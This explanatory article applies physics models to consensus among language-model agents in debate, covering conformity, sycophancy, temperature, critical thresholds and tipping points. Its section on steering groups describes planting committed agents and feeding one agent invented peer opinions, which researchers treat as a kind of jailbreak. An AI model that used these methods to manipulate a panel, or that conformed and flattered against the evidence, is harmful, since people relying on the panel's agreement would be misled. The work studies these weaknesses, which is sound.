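# Biased and False Consensus in Groups of Language-Model Agents: Conformity, Noise and the Critical Threshold

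## How groups of language-model agents reach agreement, and how agreement can mislead

A language model is a program that continues a text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In research on groups of these models, an agent is a language model that another program prompts repeatedly to give or revise an answer, usually after showing it other agents' answers. Developers have tried such groups on questions in law, finance and medicine, hoping that several answers checked against each other will be better than a single one, and they often are. But agents that see each other's answers also tend to move towards the majority's answer, and a group can become unanimous for reasons that have little to do with the question.

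A group reaches a biased consensus when nearly all its agents agree on an option that a bias favours but the merits of the question do not. It reaches a false consensus when nearly all of them agree on a factually wrong answer. The agents are often copies of one model and share its leanings, so a bias that is barely noticeable in one agent may determine the group's decision. Most experiments on this used models that were small or already old by late 2026, so their numbers may not hold for the leading models.

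### One debate, step by step

Du and colleagues introduced the usual debate format in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023). Every agent first answers the question alone. A program then pastes the other agents' answers into each agent's prompt, with a request for an updated answer, and repeats this for a set number of rounds. Most of their experiments used three agents and two rounds. The agents usually converged, though not always on the right answer.

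In a group of eleven agents choosing between A and B, seven might choose A in the first round and four might choose B. In the second round, each agent reads the other agents' answers. Those that chose A see six answers for A and four for B, while those that chose B see seven for A and three for B. Every agent therefore sees a majority for A, and that majority is larger for the agents that chose B. If two of them switch, the split becomes nine to two, and the last two may well follow in the next round.

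The collective opinion, m, measures this drift as the share of agents choosing A minus the share choosing B. If seven agents choose A and four choose B, m is 3/11, or about 0.27. At nine to two it is about 0.64, and at unanimity it is 1 if all choose A or −1 if all choose B. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) and *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Okawa, 2026), the two main attempts to apply physics to these groups, both use this measure.

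An important difference between experiments is whether agents see each other's reasoning or only each other's choices. In the original debates, agents shared whole answers, including their reasoning. In Okawa's controlled experiments, they see only a list of the others' choices. De Marzo and colleagues also hide the agent's own previous choice. They pick one agent at random, show it what all the others support, and record its new choice. Because a bare list contains no arguments, any change in an agent's answer after seeing one is due either to how many others support each choice or to chance.

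### Temperature and logit bias

Before each word, the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every word it could produce next. Software turns these scores into probabilities and uses them to draw the next word at random. The sampling temperature, T, controls how much differences between the scores affect the draw.

Suppose an agent at temperature T = 1 picks A with probability 60% and B with probability 40%. With the same underlying scores, it picks A 69% of the time at T = 0.5, about 98% at T = 0.1, and always at T = 0. At T = 2, it picks A only 55% of the time. The scores favor A equally in every case, and temperature changes only how often the agent picks it.

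Logit bias is a setting that makes a chosen word more or less likely. OpenAI describes it as a number that its software adds to the word's logit before the draw. The number ranges from −100, which in most cases blocks the word, to 100, which forces it. For the agent above, at T = 1, a logit bias of 1 on A would raise its probability from 60% to about 80%. Researchers can use this setting to add a bias of known size, as Okawa does, but the model keeps any bias it already had.

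Some newer models no longer offer the temperature setting. OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many companies' models, lists it as unsupported for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, and developers in the OpenAI forum thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models* quote an error message to the same effect. Results that depend on changing the temperature therefore apply most directly to older models and to those that users run themselves.

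### Bias, conformity and sycophancy

An agent's bias is its pull towards one option when the other agents are evenly split. The bias can be trivial. When Okawa asks agents to choose between the symbols O and I, models lean one way even though neither choice could be better. The bias can also be a social stereotype, as in a second task where agents assign jobs such as arranging food or coordinating security to either Jane or John.

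Conformity is the tendency to adopt the majority's option, whatever it is. In Solomon Asch's classic experiments in the 1950s, confederates gave an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line before the real subject answered. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the experiment with five confederates per group and found that subjects erred 33% of the time, in line with Asch's results. Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, built a version for language models, in which six other agents answer first and the tested model answers last. In their example, an agent that would have correctly named Ganymede as the largest moon in the solar system can switch to Titan after its peers have all named Titan.

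Conformity can be reasonable. An unsure agent that learns that seven of ten competent judges chose A has good reason to lean towards A. Weng and colleagues also ran trials in which the six peers gave the right answer, and models that had been wrong on their own often switched to it. Conformity becomes a problem when the majority's answers carry less information than their number suggests.

Sycophancy is agreeing with what a user or another agent has just claimed in order to please them, whatever the claim's merits. If a user backs B while ten peers back A, sycophancy towards the user pulls an agent towards B, whereas conformity pulls it towards A. In a debate among equals, the two are hard to tell apart because both move an agent towards the others' answers. Okawa's theory covers both with a single parameter for social influence. "Conformity" measured in such a debate may therefore include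 some sycophancy.

### What an agreement is worth

A consensus can be biased without being false. If a group unanimously chooses the symbol O when no symbol is correct, the choice reflects a quirk of the model but is not a factual error. A false consensus can also arise without bias, when a few unlucky first answers lead the rest of the group to a wrong one. A consensus is both biased and false when the agents agree on a wrong answer that they already leaned toward.

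How much an observer should trust unanimity depends on whether the judges err independently. Suppose eleven judges each have a 60% chance of being right on a two-option question, and neither option was more likely beforehand. If they err independently, their majority is right about 75% of the time, and when all eleven agree, the odds that they are right are about 86 to 1. If they always make the same mistakes, they agree every time, and the odds are 3 to 2, the same as for a single judge.

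Copies of one model fall somewhere between these extremes. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed answers that students had drawn from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, 50 per question, on graduate-level science questions with four options. The largest model gave the same answer in at least 80% of the draws on about three quarters of the questions. On those questions, its most common answer was wrong 48% of the time. The students wrote their own prompts and did not record the exact model version. Ding therefore repeated the comparison on 48 questions with a fixed prompt and a known version, and the large model was again more consistent than the smaller one but no more accurate. Each answer was drawn without access to the others, so conformity played no part in their agreement.

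Different models are more independent than copies of one model, but they still tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models on large benchmarks and found that pairs often chose the same wrong answer, more so when both were accurate. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked ten model judges (five open-weight models, each with two styles of prompt) which of two responses was better. The correlation between two judges' errors averaged about 0.21. The standard formula for the equivalent number of independent judges is n / (1 + (n − 1)r), where n is the number of judges and r is that average correlation. Here it gives 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21), or about 3.5, so the ten judges reduced statistical uncertainty about as much as 3.5 independent judges would have.

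Stronger models also make correlated errors. On one benchmark the errors of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies, had a correlation of 0.56, so the three judges were worth about 1.4 independent ones. Their majority was still right 93% of the time, better than any other panel that Hossain and colleagues tested on that benchmark. A panel can therefore be accurate even when its errors are highly correlated, but the second and third votes add little to the first, and when one judge gets a question wrong, the others are likely to get it wrong too.

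The number of options also affects whether a vote picks the right answer. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) models wrong answers as either scattered across the options or concentrated on a shared attractor, a wrong answer that many models are prone to give. If they are scattered, the right answer can win with a modest share of the votes. With only two options, every agent that errs votes for the same wrong answer.

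In all of this work the models answered separately. Debate adds copying to any errors they already share. When the eleven agents move from a 7–4 vote for A in the first round to 11–0 in the third, the four new votes are mostly a response to the first seven, unless the agents exchanged arguments relevant to the question. An observer who sees only the final count will treat those four votes as new evidence.

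### Three ways to steer a group

Agents respond to what they see of the group, so anyone who controls that view can influence the outcome. The most direct method is to plant committed agents, which give the same answer whatever the others choose. Adding three that always answer B to the eleven agents above changes the visible vote from seven against four to seven against seven. De Marzo and colleagues call such agents "stubborn" and find that enough of them can permanently change a group's choice, even if the experimenter later removes them.

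A prompt can present invented peer opinions to a single agent. It lists ten agents that do not exist, most of them in favour of B, and the real agent answers after reading the list. De Marzo and colleagues regard this as a kind of jailbreak, a way to get an answer that the model would not give if asked directly. Weng and colleagues use the same technique to measure how a model responds to peers, with six peers whose answers the experimenters choose. In milder versions, a minority looks larger than it is because it posts more often than the rest or because an algorithm promotes its posts.

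An operator can influence a group's consensus by changing its settings, while leaving every participant and message genuine. The operator can lower the temperature, so that each agent more reliably gives the answer it is most inclined to give, or change which agents see each other's messages. In Okawa's experiments, groups whose members each saw only some of the others ended with a weaker consensus. Settings can mislead a group without any ill intent, because someone has to choose a temperature and a visibility rule for every debate, and may choose badly without ever finding out.

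### The comparison with a magnet

The physics in this field comes from the study of magnets. Each atom in a piece of iron acts as a tiny magnet. Neighbouring atoms pull each other into line, and heat knocks them out of it. In very hot iron, the heat is strong enough to keep the atoms pointing in all directions, so the piece as a whole is not magnetic. When the iron cools below about 770 °C, the pull between atoms becomes the stronger effect and they begin to line up. Physicists call such an abrupt change in a collective state a phase transition. Near that temperature, a weak magnet held beside the iron can determine which way the atoms turn. The iron can stay magnetised after the outside magnet is removed.

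In the analogy, each agent corresponds to an atom, and its answer to the direction the atom points. Conformity corresponds to the pull between atoms, sampling temperature to the heat, and the agents' shared bias to the weak magnet nearby. The analogy suggests that a group's behaviour could change sharply when conformity, relative to noise, passes a critical threshold, and that beyond this point a slight bias could sway the whole group. The theory gives a formula for the threshold.

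A phase transition in the strict sense exists only in an infinitely large group. A lump of iron has enough atoms to come close, but a typical debate has between three and ten agents, and for groups that small the theory predicts a gradual crossover instead of a jump. Lowering the temperature can also produce near-unanimity without any conformity. The agent in the earlier example chose A 60% of the time at T = 1 and 98% of the time at T = 0.1. Eleven such agents that never saw each other's answers would all choose A in about 83% of trials at T = 0.1. Experimenters therefore have to rule out this effect before they attribute near-unanimity to conformity.

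## The theory of the critical threshold

Okawa's theory reduces a debate round to one equation, m(t+1) = tanh(K·m(t) + B) plus noise. In it, m(t) is the collective opinion in round t, K is the agents' conformity strength and B is their bias. Applying the equation repeatedly predicts the debate's outcome. For an unbiased group, the theory predicts that opinion will stay about evenly split if K is below 1 and that one option will come to dominate if K is above 1.

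### From one agent's choice to the group's next vote

Okawa starts with a cost that represents the tension an agent is under when it gives a certain answer. A language model computes no such cost. The cost is only a way to describe how often the agent picks each option. Every visible peer that chose A lowers the cost of answering A by an amount c, the conformity per peer, and every visible peer that chose B raises it by c. A bias towards A lowers it by a further b. For answer B, the signs are reversed. If the agent sees nA peers choosing A and nB choosing B, then:

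cost of A = −c(nA − nB) − b

cost of B = +c(nA − nB) + b

On a factual question, b combines a pull towards the correct answer with any bias against it, and the theory treats both alike. If the pull towards the correct answer is 0.03 and the bias against it is 0.08, the net pull is 0.05 towards the wrong answer.

The agent then picks each option with a probability proportional to e^(−cost/T). This is the softmax rule, which software also uses to turn a model's logits into probabilities. With two options, it gives:

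P(A) − P(B) = tanh[(c(nA − nB) + b) / T]

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to +1 and passes through zero with a slope of 1. A weak pull therefore shifts the agent's choice roughly in proportion to the pull's strength, and a strong pull makes the choice nearly certain.

The last step replaces what each agent sees with the group average. If an agent sees z peers, Okawa approximates nA − nB by z·m. In the earlier seven-to-four split, A leads by two votes in the lists that its own supporters see and by four in the others, whereas the approximation gives every agent 2.7. With c = 0.1, b = 0.05 and T = 0.8, the two kinds of agent would choose A next with probabilities of 65% and 75%, or 68.9% on average. The approximation gives 69.1%, so little is lost. Collecting the constants gives the mean-field equation:

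m(t+1) = tanh(K·m(t) + B) + noise, with K = c·z / T and B = b / T

De Marzo and colleagues write the same curve as tanh[β(m + h)], so their β is K and their βh is B.

The averaging works less well when each agent has only a few fixed neighbours. De Nobili (2026), in *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, places agents on a square grid where each sees four others, and compares them with a magnet on the same grid. The exact threshold for that magnet is a coupling of 0.4407 per neighbour, or K = 1.76 over all four, instead of the 1 that averaging gives. On a grid, clusters of neighbours can agree among themselves while the group as a whole stays divided.

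The equation is much older than language models. The economists William Brock and Steven Durlauf applied it to people in *Discrete Choice with Social Interactions* (2001). In their model, as *Collective behaviours in the stock market* (2014) explains, a person weighs a private benefit, a benefit from matching what they expect others to choose, and a random element. If the random element follows a logistic distribution, the average choice obeys the same tanh equation. Castellano, Fortunato and Loreto reviewed the wider family of such models in *Statistical physics of social dynamics* (2007; journal version 2009). De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia had already fitted the unbiased version to language models in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024). Okawa adds a bias term and translates the parameters into debate settings, such as the temperature and the number of visible peers.

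### Why the threshold is at K = 1

Without bias, the equation is m(t+1) = tanh(K·m(t)), and an even split, m = 0, stays even. Close to zero, tanh(x) is almost equal to x, so each round multiplies a small imbalance by about K. If K is 0.83, an imbalance of 0.01 shrinks to less than 0.002 in ten rounds. If K is 1.25, it grows to about 0.09 in the same time and keeps growing until the curve flattens and the group settles at 0.71.

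The even split is still a solution above K = 1, but it is unstable, so a small imbalance grows. *Discrete Choice with Generalized Social Interactions* (2026) proves for a broad class of these models that an unstable equilibrium implies several stable ones. Here there are two stable equilibria, one on each side of the even split, and which one an unbiased group reaches depends on chance.

Above the threshold, m rises continuously but very steeply from zero, reaching 0.17 at K = 1.01 and 0.50 at K = 1.1. Physicists call this a continuous phase transition. The threshold value of 1 depends on the softmax rule, but *Integrating economic and psychological insights in binary choice models with social interactions* points out that several equilibria can also arise when the random elements are not logistic.

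### A worked example with eleven agents

Suppose each of eleven agents sees the other ten, with a conformity of 0.1 per peer and a bias of 0.05 towards A. K is then 1/T and B is 0.05/T. The table gives the collective opinion at five temperatures, without the noise term. These values are calculated for illustration and do not come from measurements or from Okawa's paper.

| Temperature | K | Agents that cannot see each other | Debate without bias | Debate with bias |
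|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.83 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.23 |
| 1.1 | 0.91 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.34 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 1.11 | 0.06 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 0.06 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

At T = 1.2, debate raises the collective opinion from 0.04 to 0.23, and A's share of the votes from 52% to 61%. At T = 0.8, it raises the opinion from 0.06 to 0.77, and A's share from 53% to 89%. Lowering T hardly changes how agents answer alone, because their bias is so small, so almost all of the increase at the lower temperature comes from conformity.

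Conformity amplifies bias even well below the threshold of K = 1. For small values, the solution is approximately m = B / (1 − K), so at K = 0.83 the group would have about six times the bias of a lone agent. The actual figure in the table is a little over five, because tanh flattens out.

The figures for debates are also long-run values, and a debate may stop long before reaching them. At T = 0.8, the equation gives 0.06 in the first round, 0.23 in the third, 0.56 in the sixth and 0.75 in the tenth. An experiment with three rounds would find a much weaker consensus than the long-run value, even if the theory were exactly right. Convergence is slow near K = 1 and fast well above it.

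### What changes in a small group

Each agent draws its answer at random, and in a small group these draws do not average out. If every answer is close to a coin toss, the collective opinion of N agents typically differs from its expected value by about 1/√N. For eleven agents that is 0.30, roughly five times the collective opinion that bias alone produces in the first round at T = 0.8, so only about 58% of first rounds would have a majority for A.

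Okawa derives the noise by letting agents revise one at a time, so that each change of answer moves m by 2/N. The noise is larger if agents see only some of their peers, because chance then also affects which answers each agent reads. If every agent in the example saw five peers instead of ten, K would halve, to 0.42 at T = 1.2 and 0.63 at T = 0.8, and the noise would rise to more than 0.4. Showing each agent fewer answers therefore moves the group away from the threshold and makes the threshold less sharp.

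For eleven agents that revise one at a time, one can calculate exactly how often each split occurs in the long run. The absolute value of m, which Okawa uses to measure the strength of a consensus, would average 0.47 at T = 1.2 and 0.72 at T = 0.8. The group would be unanimous 7% of the time at the higher temperature and 31% at the lower one. These differences are clear, but far from a switch between disorder and order. Even eleven fair coins have an average |m| of 0.25, so the average in a small group never falls to the zero that the theory predicts for an infinite one.

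The direction of the consensus is less reliable than the mean-field values suggest. In the same calculation, the majority favours B, against the bias, 40% of the time at T = 1.2 and 28% at T = 0.8. The signed average of m is therefore 0.13 at T = 1.2 and 0.36 at T = 0.8, well below the 0.23 and 0.77 in the table. A small group above the threshold usually agrees strongly, but a weak bias only makes it more likely to agree on the option the bias favours.

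A group can cross K = 1 without becoming unanimous. An agent facing unanimous peers still dissents with probability about e^(−2K), so a group of N agents has about N·e^(−2K) dissenters per round. That number falls below one when K exceeds (ln N)/2, the limit that De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia give for full coordination. The limit is 1.2 for eleven agents and about 3.5 for a thousand. A large unbiased group with K between 1 and this limit has a stable majority and a persistent minority.

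### What bias does to the threshold

An infinite group would have no noise of this kind, but bias would still remove the sharp threshold. In the table, the values with bias rise from 0.23 to 0.77 in fairly even steps, with no abrupt change at K = 1. Without bias, the values stay at zero up to K = 1 and then climb abruptly.

The reason is the slope of the tanh curve at the point where the group settles. At K = 1 without bias, the slope is exactly 1, so a small disturbance does not fade at the usual rate, and the group's response to a tiny bias is disproportionately large. With bias, the group settles further along the curve, where it is flatter. In the example, the slope never exceeds about 0.8 on the side that the bias favours, which means the group amplifies a small extra push about fivefold at most. A singularity would require the slope to reach 1. (A state that opposes the bias can still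 appear abruptly, at some K above 1.)

De Nobili makes the same point about magnets, where an external field replaces the phase transition with a smooth crossover. A strict phase transition would need an infinite group with no net bias, but real groups are finite and language models nearly always have some preference between two labels. The critical threshold is still a useful reference point because amplification is large around it. However, a smooth rise in consensus as the temperature falls does not show that a group has crossed the threshold, because B also rises.

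### More than two options

Many questions have more than two possible answers. Okawa extends the theory by giving each option its own share of the votes, pa, and its own bias, Ba. On the same scale as the two-option equation, the expected share in the next round is:

pa(t+1) = exp(2K·pa(t) + Ba) / Σb exp(2K·pb(t) + Bb)

The sum in the denominator runs over all options. Without the social influence term, the formula is the multinomial logit, a standard economic model of choice. *An equilibrium approach to modelling social interaction* (2009) restates this model in the language of statistical physics.

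The factor of 2 corrects Okawa's equation, which has only c·z/T in the exponent. Okawa states that the equation reduces to the earlier formula when there are two options, but it gives half of the earlier K. This is because the two-option version scores agreement as +1 and disagreement as −1, while the many-option version scores them as 1 and 0. Estimating conformity with one version and applying it in the other therefore misplaces the threshold by a factor of two.

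An even split among q equally attractive options becomes unstable at K = q/2, which is 1 for two options, as before, and 2 for four. More options make an even split more robust because each option starts with a smaller share of agents for others to copy.

With three or more options, however, the group can also reach a consensus while the even split is still stable. For example, with four options, no bias and K = 1.75, small imbalances around an even 25% split die out. But if one option starts with more than about 39% of the votes and the others share the rest equally, its share grows to 84%. In this case the collective opinion does jump, and the outcome depends on the first round. In a group of ten, an option needs only four votes to pass 39%, and it can easily get them by chance.

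### Mixed groups

If agents differ, each type has its own conformity Kk and bias Bk, and the group's next opinion is the average of their responses:

m(t+1) = Σk wk·tanh(Kk·m(t) + Bk) + noise

Here wk is the share of agents of type k. Okawa argues that averaging different curves produces a less steep one, so mixed groups reach weaker agreement. Whether mixed groups actually agree less depends on how the agents differ.

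If none of the agents are biased, the even split becomes unstable when their average conformity exceeds 1. Mixing strong and weak conformists therefore does not change the threshold, but weakens the consensus above it. If half the agents have K = 2.1 and the other half K = 0.4, their average is 1.25 and the group settles at 0.47. A uniform group with K = 1.25 settles at 0.71. The strong conformists are already close to their maximum, and the weak ones respond too little to compensate.

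Opposite biases raise the threshold. If half the agents have B = 0.5 and the other half B = −0.5, a balanced group becomes unstable only at K = 1.27. With biases of ±1, the threshold rises to K = 2.4. This suggests choosing models for a panel because their biases differ, not merely because different companies made them.

Mixing temperatures is a special case in which each agent's K and B are divided by its own T. In a group with temperatures of 1.4, 1.5 and 1.6, the average of 1/T is 0.669, compared with 0.667 when all agents are at 1.5. Average conformity is therefore slightly higher in the mixed group, and the three curves are so similar that averaging them changes almost nothing. Any large benefit from such a narrow mix would have to come from something the theory leaves out.

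### Is sampling temperature the noise?

Okawa identifies the T in the equation with the sampling temperature. For an agent that answers with a single token, this is partly true by construction, because the software divides the logits by T. For a fixed prompt, halving the temperature therefore doubles the log-odds between A and B. If the gap between the logits also grows in proportion to the majority, both K and B are proportional to 1/T. Any group with positive conformity would then cross the threshold at a low enough temperature.

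De Marzo and colleagues tested this dependence by measuring how often single agents chose an option for different majorities. For Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 32B, the fitted conformity K hardly changed between temperatures of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. If K were proportional to 1/T, it should have fallen to a fifth of its value between T = 0.1 and T = 0.5.

A likely explanation is that most of the randomness came from changes in the prompt rather than from sampling. De Marzo and colleagues gave the peers new random names and shuffled the list before every query. If these details shift the model's logits, the answer can vary from prompt to prompt even when the model always picks its most likely token, and lowering the temperature cannot remove that variation. In a real debate, where the wording of messages changes constantly, the effective noise may likewise depend little on temperature.

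De Nobili found that raising the temperature reduced both the conformity and the bias of three small models, at rates that differed from model to model. This effect is less simple than the formula implies. If both were proportional to 1/T, their ratio would stay constant. Instead, each group follows its own path through the combinations of K and B as the temperature rises, so no single critical temperature applies to all models.

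The word "temperature" has another meaning in this literature. In *Physics of Agents*, El, Paeng and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of cost and choice rule to describe more than 10,000 groups of agents that exchanged written messages. They found that the groups were below a critical "social temperature", which they located by varying a temperature in their fitted equations, not the sampling temperature of the language models. This means that social influence was strong relative to the randomness in the agents' behaviour, but it does not show at which sampling temperature that would change.

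Their work does support the general form of the theory. Their agents had distinct personas and both friendly and unfriendly ties. A version of the theory with separate strengths for the different ties predicted the agents' next opinions with 75–86% balanced accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. A mean-field version that ignored who was connected to whom reached about 55–74%. Most of the models were small, but the full version also reached 80–82% for groups that combined GPT-5.6 Sol with DeepSeek V4 Flash. The rule for individual choices seems to carry over to newer models, while the averaging step loses information when ties differ.

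It is safer to measure K than to calculate it from the temperature setting. Okawa also estimates conformity by fitting the equation to changes between rounds, and the estimates for some GPT models are negative. A negative K means that agents lean away from the majority, so the threshold at K = 1 does not apply to those models. If they still agree more at low temperatures, the equation implies that bias is the cause.

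### Does influence add up over peers?

In Okawa's formula, each additional peer adds the same amount of influence, so K grows with the size of the group. At T = 1.2, the example group of eleven has K = 0.83. A group of thirteen would be at the threshold, and a group of twenty-five would have K = 2. Larger groups would therefore be much more prone to biased consensus at the same temperature and with the same model.

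The older models do not make this assumption. Brock and Durlauf divide social influence by the number of other people, so a 60–40 majority has the same pull in a group of ten as in a group of a thousand. *Patterns of consumption in a discrete choice model with asymmetric interactions* uses a similar division by N to keep the social term finite in very large populations. Okawa follows this convention when introducing the classical model but drops it for debates. The choice matters because, if agents respond to proportions, adding more of them leaves K unchanged and only reduces the noise.

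An agent that reads a list of names and answers could plausibly respond to either the count or the proportion, so only experiments can show which it does. Most of the evidence is against simple addition. De Marzo and colleagues found that conformity stayed about the same or rose slightly when they increased the group from 20 to 500 agents, whereas under simple addition it would have risen about 26-fold. In the earlier experiments of De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, conformity fell in larger groups for most models. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) reports conformity rates of 55–65% for GPT-4o-mini in groups of 10 to 40, with no trend by group size.

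Some evidence also suggests that the last dissenter matters more than the equation implies. In the theory, going from five agreeing peers to six shifts the pull by exactly as much as going from three to four. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) recounts that a single ally reduced conformity in Asch's experiments from about 32% to 5.5%. Weng and colleagues varied how many of six peers agreed with each other and also saw a sharp change between five and six, although in one of their set-ups Qwen2-72B moved in the opposite direction to the other models.

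The formula K = c·z/T is therefore best read as describing one group size at a time. In a group of fixed size, hiding some of the answers plausibly weakens their total influence, and Okawa's results with partial visibility fit that. But a value of c measured with ten agents would predict a far larger K for a thousand, whereas the measurements so far suggest that K stays about the same or falls.

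## The theory of lasting misalignment and tipping points

A group of agents can keep an answer that its members would not choose if their peers were evenly split. In one simulation by De Marzo and colleagues, fifty copies of Gemma 3 27B, a mid-sized open-weight model, choose between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification". Groups that start evenly split settle on self-identification. When 90% of the agents start on biological sex classification, almost every group keeps that answer, although the prompt differs only in the list of other agents' answers.

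De Marzo and colleagues call this collective misalignment. They define a group as misaligned when its consensus opposes the agents' own bias, whether that bias is good or bad. If the bias is a stereotype, the "misaligned" state may be the better one. The same mathematics also describes a group that keeps a correct answer against its members' inclinations.

### How the equation gains a second stable solution

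In the notation of De Marzo and colleagues, with K for their β, the mean-field equation is m = tanh[K(m + h)], where h = B/K is the bias expressed as a lead in votes. If h is 0.1 in favour of option A, the bias cancels a lead of 0.1 for option B (a 55–45 split).

The solutions are easiest to find on a graph with the current collective opinion on the horizontal axis and the agents' average next choice on the vertical axis. The equation traces an S-shaped curve, and a diagonal line marks the points where the next opinion equals the current one. The group can only settle where the curve crosses the diagonal. Opinion moves towards A where the curve is above the diagonal and towards B where it is below.

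When conformity is weak, the S-shaped curve is shallow and crosses the diagonal once, on A's side. As conformity (K) increases, the curve steepens and its lower left part sinks until it touches the diagonal on B's side. If K increases further, this point of contact splits into a stable and an unstable crossing. The stable crossing is the metastable state, in which most agents choose B although their bias favours A.

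For K = 2 and h = 0.1, the crossings lie at 0.97, −0.20 and −0.93. The outer two are stable, and the middle one is a tipping point. If more than 60% of the agents choose B, the group moves to about 96% for B; if fewer do, it returns to A. These figures and the other worked numbers below are calculated from the equations, not measured.

Agents with these values choose A 60% of the time when their peers are evenly split. If each agent's first answer follows that preference independently, a group of fifty starts on the wrong side of the watershed in about 0.1% of trials, and a group of eleven in about 10%. A large group therefore needs a push to reach the metastable state, such as a lopsided starting list or planted agents.

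### Where the metastable state can exist

The metastable state first appears when the curve just touches the diagonal. At that point, the curve and the diagonal have the same height, so m = tanh[K(m + h)], and the same slope, which is 1. *Metastability for Glauber dynamics on the complete graph with coupling disorder* (2021) uses the same point of contact to define the critical field of a magnet.

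The slope of tanh(x) is 1 − tanh²(x), so the slope of the curve at a crossing is K(1 − m²). Setting this equal to 1 gives m = −√(1 − 1/K) on B's side. Solving the first condition for h gives h = artanh(m)/K − m, where artanh is the inverse of tanh. Inserting the value of m gives the boundary:

h_c = √(1 − 1/K) − (1/K)·artanh(√(1 − 1/K))

A metastable state exists if K is above 1 and the size of h is below h_c. Physicists call the boundary of this region the spinodal line. The last column of the table expresses this boundary as the behaviour of one agent whose peers are evenly split.

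| K | Collective opinion where the state appears | h_c | Agent's chance of choosing A at the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | −0.41 | 0.05 | 53% |
| 1.5 | −0.58 | 0.14 | 60% |
| 2 | −0.71 | 0.27 | 74% |
| 3 | −0.82 | 0.43 | 93% |

At K = 3, agents could sustain a consensus on B even if they choose A nine times out of ten when their peers are evenly split. As K grows, h_c approaches 1, the bias that would exactly cancel a unanimous majority.

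In the earlier example of eleven agents, h stays at 0.05 at every temperature because lowering the temperature raises K and B in the same proportion. The metastable state appears when the temperature falls to about 0.83, where K = 1.21.

### How many committed agents tip a group

Suppose a group has settled on A and someone adds committed agents that always answer B. Let z be their number divided by the number of ordinary agents. If m still denotes the opinion of the ordinary agents, the average over everyone present is (m − z)/(1 + z). The ordinary agents respond to this average:

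m = tanh[K·((m − z)/(1 + z) + h)]

Collecting terms turns this back into the original equation with two new parameters:

m = tanh[K′(m + h′)], with K′ = K/(1 + z) and h′ = h(1 + z) − z

Committed agents therefore shift the bias towards B. They also weaken the influence that ordinary agents have on each other, because each ordinary answer is now a smaller part of the list. Colaiori and Castellano (2016), in *Consensus versus persistence of disagreement in opinion formation*, found a similar equivalence between committed agents and an outside field in a broad family of opinion models.

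The consensus on A disappears when h′ is negative and its size reaches the boundary h_c for K′. De Marzo and colleagues state the same condition in terms of the slope. In this notation, their condition is z = K(1 − m²) − 1, which they solve together with the equation for m.

For K = 2 and h = 0.1, the numerical solution is z = 0.28 and m = 0.60. At that point K′ is 1.56 and h′ is −0.155, which matches in magnitude the boundary of 0.155 for K = 1.56. With fifty ordinary agents, z = 0.28 corresponds to 14.2 committed agents, so fifteen would be enough to tip the group. The threshold is 22% of all agents, ordinary and committed, and fifteen committed agents make up 23%. The share of ordinary agents choosing A is still 80% just before the tipping point, but nearly all of them end up choosing B just beyond it.

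The next table repeats the calculation for other values, always with fifty ordinary agents. The last column gives the number of committed agents for A that would bring the group back to A after those for B have left.

| K | h | Committed agents for B needed | Share of everyone present | After they leave | Committed agents for A needed to reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 10 | 17% | Group stays on B | 10 |
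| 2 | 0.1 | 15 | 23% | Group stays on B | 6 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 27 | 35% | Group returns to A | None |
| 3 | 0.1 | 22 | 31% | Group stays on B | 12 |

Stronger conformity makes a group harder to tip, because the ordinary agents reinforce each other's existing views more strongly. In the limit of perfect conformity, an unbiased group would tip only when the committed agents outnumbered the ordinary ones. But stronger conformity also makes the change harder to undo.

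The calculation assumes that agents respond to the proportions in the list, so newcomers dilute the influence of those already there. If each peer instead added a fixed amount of influence, as in Okawa's formula, there would be no dilution and the threshold would be z = h + h_c. In the worked example, the threshold would be 0.37, and tipping the group would take nineteen committed agents instead of fifteen.

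### Why the group does not return

In the worked example, h is 0.1, below the boundary of 0.27 at K = 2, so a state on B's side exists even without committed agents. When the fifteen committed agents leave, the ordinary agents' opinion shifts only slightly, to −0.93, and stays there. With h = 0.3, no such state exists, so the group returns to A after they leave.

This dependence on the past is called hysteresis. Two groups can have the same model, question and number of committed agents, yet hold opposite opinions because one previously faced pressure from the other side. If an experimenter slowly adds committed agents for B and then slowly removes them, the group's opinion takes a different path back.

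The agents need no memory for this to happen, because the group's past affects them only through the current answers, which every agent reads before it replies. Asking all the agents again without showing them any answers would therefore erase the effect. In the worked example, about 60% would then choose A, and from there the group would almost always settle on A.

### Why older models give different thresholds

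The best-known threshold for committed minorities comes from the naming game, in which pairs of agents try to agree on a name for something. *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities* (Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2011) studies a version with two names, A and B. An agent can hold either name or both. At each step, a randomly chosen speaker says one of its names to a randomly chosen listener. If the listener already holds that name, both agents keep only that name. Otherwise, the listener adds it.

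Xie and colleagues started with every ordinary agent holding B and a committed minority holding A. In a very large group, the consensus on B collapsed once the committed agents made up 9.79% of the group. The share of all agents holding only B was about 65% just below this threshold and zero just above it. As in the tanh equation, a stable and an unstable solution meet and disappear at the threshold.

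The threshold in the worked example is 22% of all agents, more than twice that in the naming game. As a ratio of committed to ordinary agents, the threshold is z = 0.109 in the naming game and z = 0.28 in the worked example. Tipping a group with fifty ordinary agents would therefore take six committed agents in the naming game and fifteen in the worked example.

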